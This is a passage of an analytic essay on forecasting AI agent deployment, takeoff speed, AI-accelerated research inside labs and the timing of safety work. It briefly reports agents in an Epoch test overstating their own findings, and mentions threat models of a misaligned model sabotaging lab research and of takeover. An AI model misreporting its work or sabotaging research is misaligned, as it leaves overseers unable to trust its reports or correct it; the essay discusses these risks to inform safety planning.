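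His complaint is that people trust the other methods because reference-class forecasting has a good reputation, even though the evidence for it doesn't extend to them. Experiments and project records support using the outcomes of many similar cases, but not doubling a date because things usually take longer than people expect, one of his examples of correcting for bias. The doubling may turn out to be right, but its size comes from intuition.

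Kokotajlo recommends naming the method instead. He reserves "reference class" for a large set of close matches and calls a looser comparison with fewer cases an analogy. By that standard, the 5,392 projects in the 2022 IT study are a reference class for a firm's next IT project, and the electric motor is an analogy for AI.

Some readers want to keep the old terms. One reviewer of the post argued that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking a speaker to be more specific is enough. Another found it useful to distinguish "outside" arguments, which are based on patterns, from "inside" arguments, which are about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder version of his proposal very sensible but stood by the stronger one. The dispute matters little as long as forecasters say which cases they used to calculate their number.

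### A forecast of AI itself

The most developed outside-view forecast of AI's arrival is Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It asks what someone should expect who knows only when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it and that it has not yet succeeded. The method treats each year of research, or each unit of effort, as a trial that might have succeeded. In a simple version, the chance of success in the next year is:

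1 / (failed years so far + 1 / chance in the very first year)

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, sets the first-year chance at one half. After 64 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20 percent chance of success by 2036. One half is far too high for a hard research problem, and starting from 1 in 300 instead lowers the chance by 2036 to 4 percent.

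So the answer depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson used reference classes to set. They included ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures, according to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*. His central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1 to 18 percent.

Davidson's introduction to the report defines the forecast's target as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more than the person would cost. Even a perfect forecast of when such software will exist would not give a date for an agent's deployment. A deployment forecast can start with a much narrower agent that already works, and it ends only when many firms use that agent.

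Survey forecasts of capability and deployment can be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, it was 2116. The 69-year gap is too implausible to take literally, and question wording affects the answers, but the two questions are clearly not interchangeable.

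### Four tests for a class

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, offers one test for a reference class: similar causes should have produced its outcomes. For a deployment forecast, that test and three others are worth applying:

- **Stages.** The past cases should start and end at the same stages as the new one. A record that runs from approval to opening day cannot date widespread use.
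- **Forecaster.** If the class supplies an overrun ratio, the same kind of person should have made the forecasts. A lab selling an agent and a manager installing it have different knowledge and motives.
- **Failures.** The class should include cases that never finished.
- **Obstacles.** The things that delayed the past cases should also be able to delay the new one.

| Class | Stages | Forecaster | Failures | Obstacles |
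|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | End when one organisation's system is running | Managers of the project | Mostly missing | Similar: old systems, data, approvals |
| Spread of earlier technologies | Match, if measured from launch to a share of users | None, so no ratio | Mostly missing | Partly similar: new ways of working, but less new equipment |
| Past AI promises | Vary from promise to promise | Similar | Included, and famous ones overrepresented | Often a technology that was not ready |
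| Coding agents | Close match | None, so no ratio | Missing | Milder, because code is quick to check |

No class passes all four tests, but we can often tell which way a failed test pushes the forecast. IT projects make forecasts of widespread use too early, because project durations leave out the time before an organisation decides to go ahead. If every firm needed 15 months to install an agent, a firm that waited until month 10 to begin would finish in month 25. Coding agents also make forecasts for other agents too early. Famous promises about driverless cars probably make those forecasts too late, since people remember the failures.

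Defending a single reference class invites others to argue for a different one, so Muehlhauser recommends using several and weighting them by relevance. As one commenter objected, choosing the weights brings the forecaster's own opinions back in. A partial remedy, suggested by another commenter, is to fix the list of classes before framing the question. Publishing the weights also helps, because readers can then change them.

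### One forecast worked through

Suppose a lab announces that its new accounting agent will be in routine use at a quarter of large US firms in 12 months. To forecast this, we first define a large firm as one with at least 250 employees, and routine use as at least one department relying on the agent every week. We also assume that the agent goes on sale on the day of the announcement and starts with no users.

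The definition of the agent matters most. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were already scaling at least one agent in some part of the business. A promise about "agents" in general might therefore have been true, or nearly true, when the lab made it.

We can adjust the lab's 12-month forecast using three figures from the records of projects and forecasts. For example, if work proceeds at 70 percent of the planned pace, the forecast becomes 12 / 0.7, or about 17 months.

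| Figure | Adjusted date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun ratio of 1.24 | Month 15 | Planned and actual time of the typical public-sector IT project |
| Overrun ratio of 2.0 | Month 24 | Average estimated and actual time of 106 projects at one software company |
| Pace of 65% to 75% | Months 16 to 18 | How fast the world has followed the *AI 2027* scenario |

None of the three figures behind the range of 15 to 24 months measures how long a quarter of firms take to adopt anything, so the range's narrowness is not reassuring. The ratio of 1.24 describes organisations that had already committed money to a project. The 2.0 is an average, which a few very late projects can pull above the typical case. The pace combines many subjects besides deployment, and comes from independent forecasters rather than a company selling an agent.

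Past adoption gives a fourth estimate, which ignores the lab's date. Coding agents reached 31 percent of large organisations about 12 months after Claude Code's full release. Generative AI reached 27 percent of workers in about 24 months, and 25 percent of workers used computers 36 months after IBM launched its PC. About 30 percent of large firms used AI of some kind 39 months after ChatGPT's release. The median of the four is 30 months. In Kokotajlo's terms this is an analogy, since there are only four cases, two of them overlap, and people remember all four because they succeeded.

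The agent may also never reach a quarter of large firms. Customers may not want it, the lab may withdraw it, or a general-purpose agent may replace it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from, and nobody has counted how often a promised type of agent fails in this way, so a 20 percent chance is a guess. It is in line with the yearly cancellation rates of ordinary software projects, but one firm cancelling a project is a much smaller event than a whole product failing. A more pessimistic value is 40 percent, based on Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects.

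The estimates combine as follows:

chance by month t = (1 − chance of never) × weighted average of each class's chance by month t

Each class also needs a spread around its central date. The calculation below uses a lognormal curve, the shape Little found in the software company's schedules, and puts about two-thirds of arrivals between 0.6 and 1.65 times the central date. For the pace of AI progress, it uses 70 percent, or month 17.

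| Weights | Chance of never | Chance by month 12 | Chance by month 24 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three adjusted dates equally | 0% | 22% | 69% | Month 18 |
| Three adjusted dates equally | 20% | 17% | 55% | Month 22 |
| 60% on the 1.24 ratio, 20% on each of the others | 20% | 21% | 60% | Month 20 |
| 60% on the 2.0 ratio, 20% on each of the others | 20% | 13% | 49% | Month 24 |
| Three adjusted dates equally | 40% | 13% | 42% | Month 31 |
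| Half on past adoption, the rest split equally | 20% | 10% | 41% | Month 28 |
| Half on past adoption, the rest split equally | 40% | 8% | 31% | Month 41 |

The relative weights of the three adjusted dates matter little to the forecast. Tripling the weight of one ratio relative to the others moves the even-chance date by only about two months. The two inputs that matter most have the least data behind them. Giving half the weight to past adoption moves the date by six months, and raising the chance that the forecast event never happens from 20 to 40 percent moves it by nine. If that chance were above 50 percent, there would be no even-chance date.

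This problem is larger in forecasts of AI's arrival. Epoch AI reviewed five models of when AI would become transformative or fully general, and their probabilities for 2050 ranged from 8 to 47 percent. One Epoch AI staff member gave Davidson's model half of the total weight, and another gave it 8 percent. Epoch AI warned that the combined date depended on the weights and even more on the method used to combine the forecasts.

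For the accounting agent, the row with half the weight on past adoption and a 20 percent chance of never is the most defensible, because only the adoption cases end at the right stage. It gives the lab's own date about a one in ten chance. The date also looks ambitious because the share of McKinsey's large organisations scaling any kind of agent rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while this one agent would have to gain 25 points from zero. Adoption of coding agents grew by roughly that much, but they have spread faster than any other kind.

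One fast success is weak evidence that the next promise will be kept. *In Defense of the Outside View*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one can confidently doubt each speculative technology and still be sure that some new technology will arrive. If ten labs each promised a different agent, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of delivering on time, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 percent. People would then cite the agent that succeeded as proof that such promises come true.

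The forecast should also change as time passes. Suppose the agent still hasn't reached a quarter of large firms after 24 months. With the same weights, the chance that it never will has risen from 20 to 34 percent. But the chance that it will do so within the next 12 months is 35 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first 12. If the lab repeated its promise at that point, it would be more credible than it was the first time.

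## What delays in deployment imply for the speed of AI takeoff

The forecast is that large firms will adopt the accounting agent more than a year later than its maker announced. People draw opposite conclusions from delays like this about the speed of takeoff, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly matching people at AI research to far surpassing them.

One argument is that slow deployment means a slow takeoff, because better AI needs revenue from customers, data from real use and changes across the economy, and slow adoption delays all three. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Tamay Besiroglu made a version of this argument in the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They said the Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities at about the same time, as well as on extra horsepower. They expect very capable AI to be one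 of many such changes too.

The opposite conclusion is that slow deployment hides progress. Labs keep improving their models while most firms use old ones or none, so the change is more sudden when it comes. The two views are partly about different things, because AI's abilities and its effects on the world can advance at different speeds.

### Will the economy change first?

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known argument for a slow takeoff. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. In his view, the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more intelligent AI would bring. Large economic effects would therefore come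 before the most powerful systems.

Christiano also proposed a test, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the usual rate. He still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

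In a written debate in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to how Christiano's side describes the disagreement. They say a slow takeoff means that AI affects the world sooner, but they mean sooner relative to superintelligence. They usually expect large effects at a later date than Yudkowsky does.

Yudkowsky replies that barriers to deployment could prevent the early economic effects. An AI might be able to design cheaper houses and new drugs, but building rules and drug approvals would still determine how quickly people got them. Output could then grow at its usual rate until an AI appeared that didn't need anyone's permission. The delays in adopting agents and earlier technologies support him on this point. They don't count against Christiano's claim about ability, because a slightly worse AI could still come first and go largely unused.

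Revenue gives a rough idea of whether the economic effects could still come first. People who expect a slow takeoff have generally expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $45 billion in spring 2026, which would have to grow about 220-fold to reach $10 trillion. That would take 28 months if revenue grew tenfold each year, or 40 months if it grew fivefold. If takeoff came before the second half of 2028, the economic effects that Christiano expected to see first would probably not have had time to appear.

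Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that slow integration of weaker models makes the later jump larger. A firm that wants to use a mediocre model has to connect it to old systems and rewrite procedures around its weaknesses, which can take years. Before the firm finishes, a lab may release an AI that works like a remote employee, using the same software and messaging tools as everyone else. The firm then goes directly from almost no useful AI to a very capable system.

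For this to happen, the stronger AI has to be much easier to install than the weaker one. That seems likely for the technical work, much of which a capable agent could do itself. It seems less likely for audits and access rights, because firms have long-standing rules about what a new accountant may see and sign, but few have equivalent rules for an agent.

### How much ability goes unused

A simple model shows how delay and progress interact. If ability doubles every T months and use lags behind it by L months, people are using AI as it was L months ago. The best AI is then ahead of the AI in ordinary use by a factor of:

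unused ability = 2^(L/T)

If ability doubles every 6 months and deployment lags by 24 months, the frontier is four doublings ahead of the version in use, a factor of 16. If the lag turns out 24 percent longer, as the schedule of a typical public-sector IT project does, it is just under 30 months and the factor nearly doubles to about 31. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR's latest time horizons suggest, the same two lags give factors of about 100 and 310. These factors are multiples of a measure such as the time horizon, and an AI with 16 times the time horizon is not necessarily 16 times as useful.

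A large gap does not by itself make change sudden. If the lag stays at 24 months, AI in use follows the same curve as AI in the lab, two years later and at the same speed. Change speeds up only when the lag shrinks:

doublings per month of the ability in use = (1 − monthly change in the lag) / T

Suppose the deployment lag falls from 24 months to 12 over one year. Deployed capability then doubles four times that year and grows 16-fold, instead of doubling twice and growing 4-fold as it would with a constant lag. If the lag instead rises from 24 months to 30 over the year, deployed capability doubles only once.

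By predicting a jump, Aschenbrenner is therefore predicting that the lag will fall. Yudkowsky's scenario is the extreme case, in which the lag stays long until an AI arrives that doesn't need anyone to adopt it. If a 24-month lag disappeared within three months, the capability in use would grow about 23-fold in that time.

Slow adoption today is evidence of a gap between what AI can do and how it is used, but it can't show whether that gap will close suddenly. The useful evidence on that question is whether newer AI spreads faster than older AI did. Coding agents spread faster, and so did reasoning models once OpenAI's software began choosing them automatically. In both cases, the technology itself removed part of the delay.

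### When the delay slows AI itself

In the model so far, labs improve AI at the same rate however slowly customers adopt it. If slow adoption leaves the labs with less revenue or data, the doubling time gets longer too. The table starts with the 24-month lag, then combines the longer lag with several doubling times.

| Lag | Doubling time | Growth in ability per year | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
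| 24 months | 6 months | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 29.8 months | 6 months | 4.0 times | 31 times |
| 29.8 months | 7 months | 3.3 times | 19 times |
| 29.8 months | 7.4 months | 3.1 times | 16 times |
| 29.8 months | 9 months | 2.5 times | 10 times |

The conclusion reverses when the doubling time rises by a larger percentage than the lag. In this example, that happens when the doubling time is above 7.4 months. The longer delay then leaves less unused ability than before, so the later jump is smaller. When the doubling time is between 6 and 7.4 months, both sides are partly right, because ability improves more slowly but the unused part still grows.

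Delays in deployment can slow AI progress by reducing labs' revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a six-month delay in sales would leave a lab with about a third of the revenue it expected. Labs that earn more from each unit of computing power can outbid other buyers for it. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

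However, investors pay for much of this capacity before the revenue arrives, so a delay in adoption may not affect capacity until they lose patience. A few heavy users can also bring in a lot of revenue while most firms hardly use AI, as happened in 2025. So the doubling time probably rises by a smaller percentage than the lag does, at least while capital is easy to raise.

Losing deployment data matters more for some skills than for others. Labs can generate practice problems in coding and mathematics, where a program checks the answers, but Waymo had to learn about real roads by driving on them. Office work is probably somewhere in between, since much of what an employee knows about a firm is not written down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their productivity, and he repeats the point in *Responding to objections to recursive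 self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He treats this as separate from whether AI can automate AI research. Slow deployment might therefore hold back the skills that ordinary jobs need while hardly affecting those that a lab needs.

### Labs as their own customers

This distinction matters most to the argument because a lab can use AI for AI research without any outside customers. In the invented accounting example, the lab began using its agent after 3 months. With a six-month doubling time, the lab's 3-month lag leaves a factor of only 1.4 unused, compared with 16 for customers who are 24 months behind.

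Labs already use their own models heavily. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, because a similar increase among GitHub developers led to only a modest rise in releases.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives two better measures. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the top 10 percent of researchers by agent use increased their daily use about sevenfold over the summer.

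METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which gives an idea of how much such use adds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the finding applies to well-defined tasks and came from a small team that spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

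The "twice as fast" estimate of the acceleration is much less certain than it sounds. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone also fit another explanation, that one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos, raised the level of capability without changing the trend. This explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

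Few outside experts expected so large a speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

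### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
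2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so after some months of fast progress each new one takes more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

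Anthropic's staff informally estimated a similar gain of about 12 times. But the square root comes from a convenient assumption, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

Cotra compares having ten times the labour to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside the lab. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

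### Tests of AI doing research alone

Results from direct tests are less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published, without having seen the paper. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The agents' write-ups also overstated their findings.

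In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The Epoch test sets a high bar because it compares the agents with one published success, and many human researchers who tried to match that paper from scratch would fail too. A lab can also run thousands of attempts and keep the best. But the two tests together cover only two or three research problems, so a better result on the next one would not prove much either.

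AI does better on a wider range of office and research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI failed every task that researcher Anson Ho gave it, and he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

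These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If AI did 90 percent of a researcher's work instantly and could not do the other 10 percent at all, the researcher would work ten times as fast, but an agent working alone would still fail. The tests measure whether AI can do that last 10 percent, which includes choosing a promising question and noticing that a result is wrong.

As long as people have to do the last tenth of the work, their time limits a lab's speed-up to ten times, however fast AI becomes at everything else, so the lab can get faster but its progress can't run away. If AI could do half of what remains, the limit would double to twenty. Near full automation, each small improvement in AI removes a large part of the remaining delay, so a lab's progress could speed up sharply after years of agents failing the tests.

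### Delays inside a lab

Internal use avoids the waits for customers and regulators, but three delays remain: computing power, reliability and the time it takes to check results.

In Cotra's simple model, a lab with half the experiment compute makes about 29 percent less progress in methods, and needs twice the labour to make up for it. The data centre delays described earlier can therefore slow AI research as well as sales. Labs also use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments, so rising customer demand can leave less compute for experiments in the short run, even though the revenue pays for more later.

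Compute matters even more if labour can't replace it. If researchers spend a quarter of a project waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, making everything else instant would make the project only four times as fast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a similar delay to its forecasting model, the time a lab needs to train a new AI with its improved methods. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

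Reliability is a smaller obstacle in a lab than in a business. When an agent ruins an experiment, the lab loses some computing time, while a bank's agent can disclose customers' data. But small error rates compound over long projects. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with no way to recover, completes a 100-step project only 37 percent of the time. According to OpenAI's own figures, its researchers still often had to step in on longer tasks.

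Checking is the most disputed of the three. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI now excels at. AI has produced hundreds of important mathematical results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. It did so largely by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a method makes a model better.

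One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. One of its main ingredients, a way for a model to weigh different parts of a text, was already known. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the ingredients two years earlier. A system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have done so.

The comparison with mathematics leaves out the time and money needed to check results. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, but a lab learns whether a new method works at full scale only by training a large model, which takes weeks and a great deal of money. Small experiments are cheaper but can mislead. The agents in Epoch's test also overstated their own results, and someone has to check the claims of a system that does this. Whether AI can take over this checking is probably the most important open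 question about the pace of research inside a lab.

### Forecasts of takeoff after the METR report

The AI Futures Project issued new forecasts, mainly because of METR's findings, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after the METR report. In the same month, Patel announced that his views had changed over about three months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil explained his longer forecast in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

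| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
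| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's date of 2040 looks far from the other dates partly because it is for full automation, which includes physical work and requires deployment. A lab can automate its research without either. A closer comparison is the probability that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil puts at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. Both think that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

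Lifland and colleagues start with METR's estimate of a doubling, attribute about 80 percent of it to AI, and get an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. On that measure, the world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the same group had estimated that overall progress was behind it. Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

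They then extrapolated to the first milestone in several ways. Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match METR's 1.7 gives February 2027.

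The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Most rely on data from one company, much of it unpublished. The February date also comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed an important test, and the group could not reach a firm conclusion about why. If the overall acceleration were 1.4 times instead of 2, the same 80 percent share would mean an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3 times, at the top of the range Greenblatt had predicted.

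The group's earlier dates also moved in both directions, so the new ones may well move again. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Erdil mainly doubts that there will be what forecasters call a software-only singularity. In that scenario, a lab's computing power is fixed and its data roughly fixed, but better AI keeps finding ways to use them more efficiently. Each improvement speeds up the next, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects that fully automated research will probably accelerate a lot, and that it will then quickly fix current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something.

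The effect of deployment delays on takeoff depends on whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. If Erdil is right, AI can't improve for long without more chips and data, which cost money and come from a growing industry. Slow adoption would then slow takeoff, as the first view holds. If Kokotajlo is right, a lab needs only the computing power it already has, and years of slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect it. Firms would still be installing older agents when much stronger ones appeared.

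Patel's forecast has moved closer to Kokotajlo's, but his view of ordinary jobs has not changed. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, largely because models learn so poorly on the job. He now expects automated researchers to arrive first and then solve such problems. His new forecast does not predict fast adoption in offices before then, so slow adoption there is not evidence against it.

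Christiano has greatly shortened his forecast. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. World output is still growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year that Christiano's test requires. If superintelligence did arrive that soon, it would come before the four-year doubling of output that he expected to see first. Yudkowsky would then have been right about the economy, even if weaker AI had come first, as Christiano predicted.

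## What delays in deployment imply for the timing of safety work

Slow adoption gives people who work on AI safety more time to prepare only for the dangers that come from wide use. In the invented accounting example, the lab's own staff start using the agent in month 3, whether half of large firms use it by month 72 or only by month 96.

### Sorting safety work by its deadline

| Safety work | Needed by | Month in the example | Month if wide use comes two years late |
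|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights, alignment testing, oversight of research agents | Internal use | 3 | 3 |
| Release testing | Public release | 12 | 12 |
| Liability rules, incident reporting, protection of infrastructure | Wide use | 72 | 96 |

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. A thief can copy them as soon as training ends, so security has to be in place by the first internal use at the latest. Alignment testing checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A lab needs the results before it lets the model write code or run experiments, because a model with other goals could sabotage the lab's research, including its safety research. Staff also need a way to monitor research agents from the first day the lab uses them.

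Release testing is mostly about what outsiders could do with the model, such as getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Liability rules, which determine who pays when an agent causes harm, matter more as more firms use agents.

Protecting infrastructure fits the last group less well. Criminals don't need purchasing approval, so they could use a capable model to attack power grids or hospitals soon after its release, while most firms are still running trials.

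The work needed for wide use also tends to take the longest. A rough rule for the latest safe starting date is:

latest start = date needed − planned duration × expected overrun ratio

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in 2021, and it will not fully apply until August 2028, about seven years later. For a law that took this long to be ready in month 72, lawmakers would have to begin a year before the lab first demonstrated the accounting agent. If wide use came two years late, they could begin in month 12 instead.

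*Which questions can't we punt* similarly sorts questions about AI strategy by whether researchers can postpone them. It puts the alignment of superintelligent AI, coups that use powerful AI and the welfare of AI systems among the later-stage issues, where more of the questions can wait. It doesn't recommend ignoring those areas, but it calls for researchers to show that a question is timely as well as important and neglected. The case for waiting is weakest if takeoff is fast. If a lab went from automated research to superintelligence within months, the deadline for aligning superintelligence would fall shortly after internal use, long before most firms had adopted agents.

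### When a year of work is worth most

A deadline gives the latest date for starting safety work, but not the best one. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers how the timing of safety work affects its value in reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

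Other kinds of work are worth more early on. Correcting a movement's course helps more the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruits can bring in others, so Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

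He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would help set a direction or give the field credibility. At the time, the median expert in a survey of 174 expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over, and many forecasts are for much earlier dates.

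The change matters most for movement growth. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, at 10 to 25 percent a year. At 20 percent, effort put into growth multiplies about 95-fold over 25 years, close to Ord's figure of 100, but only 1.7-fold over three years. Recruiting is therefore a poor way to prepare a safeguard that a lab will need next year.

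Safety work is harder to plan for distant deployments than for current systems. A security engineer can inspect the computers that hold this year's model weights, whereas a lawyer drafting liability rules for 2032 has to guess what agents will do and who will control them. This favours starting with incident reporting, which produces the information that detailed rules will need.

### Planning for early dates or for many dates

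Uncertainty about when AI will arrive adds a reason to do direct work now. If very capable AI comes early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra person makes more difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this argument by comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One extra year of work is then worth ten times as much if the total is a tenth as large. This gives:

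value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

Subscript 1 means early arrival and subscript 2 means late arrival. The symbol p is the probability of each, n is the relevance of present work, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the time people need a solution.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These medians imply that direct work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. But the combined ratio ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to about 150, using the highest.

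In a second model, work attracted more work, so effort grew exponentially. This made work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI, reversing the first model's result. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only weakly that early AI deserved more attention.

Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that help is scarcest if AI comes soon but thinks this argument leaves too much out. More time allows people to build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought also roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The estimated value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence.

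On those figures, researchers who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should favour the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. It is less likely for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Forethought calls the work a rough note, and its comparison deliberately leaves out how likely each date is.

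Another view, called broad timelines, is that people shouldn't plan around either an early date or a late one. Its supporters point out that experts disagree by decades and that most individual forecasters also give a wide range. Even someone with a median of 2030 may give a substantial chance to a date after 2040. A government can't just choose the date it prefers, and if it waits until the experts agree, it may be too late to do much.

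Supporters therefore want a mixture of projects, including some that take years to have an effect, such as founding an organisation or a research field. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world within five years, a book that needs five years to have any effect keeps about 80 percent of the expected value it would have if there were no such chance. If the transformation comes late, different companies, governments and technologies may matter, so plans tied closely to today's leading labs could become useless.

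People who favour planning for early dates have two main replies:

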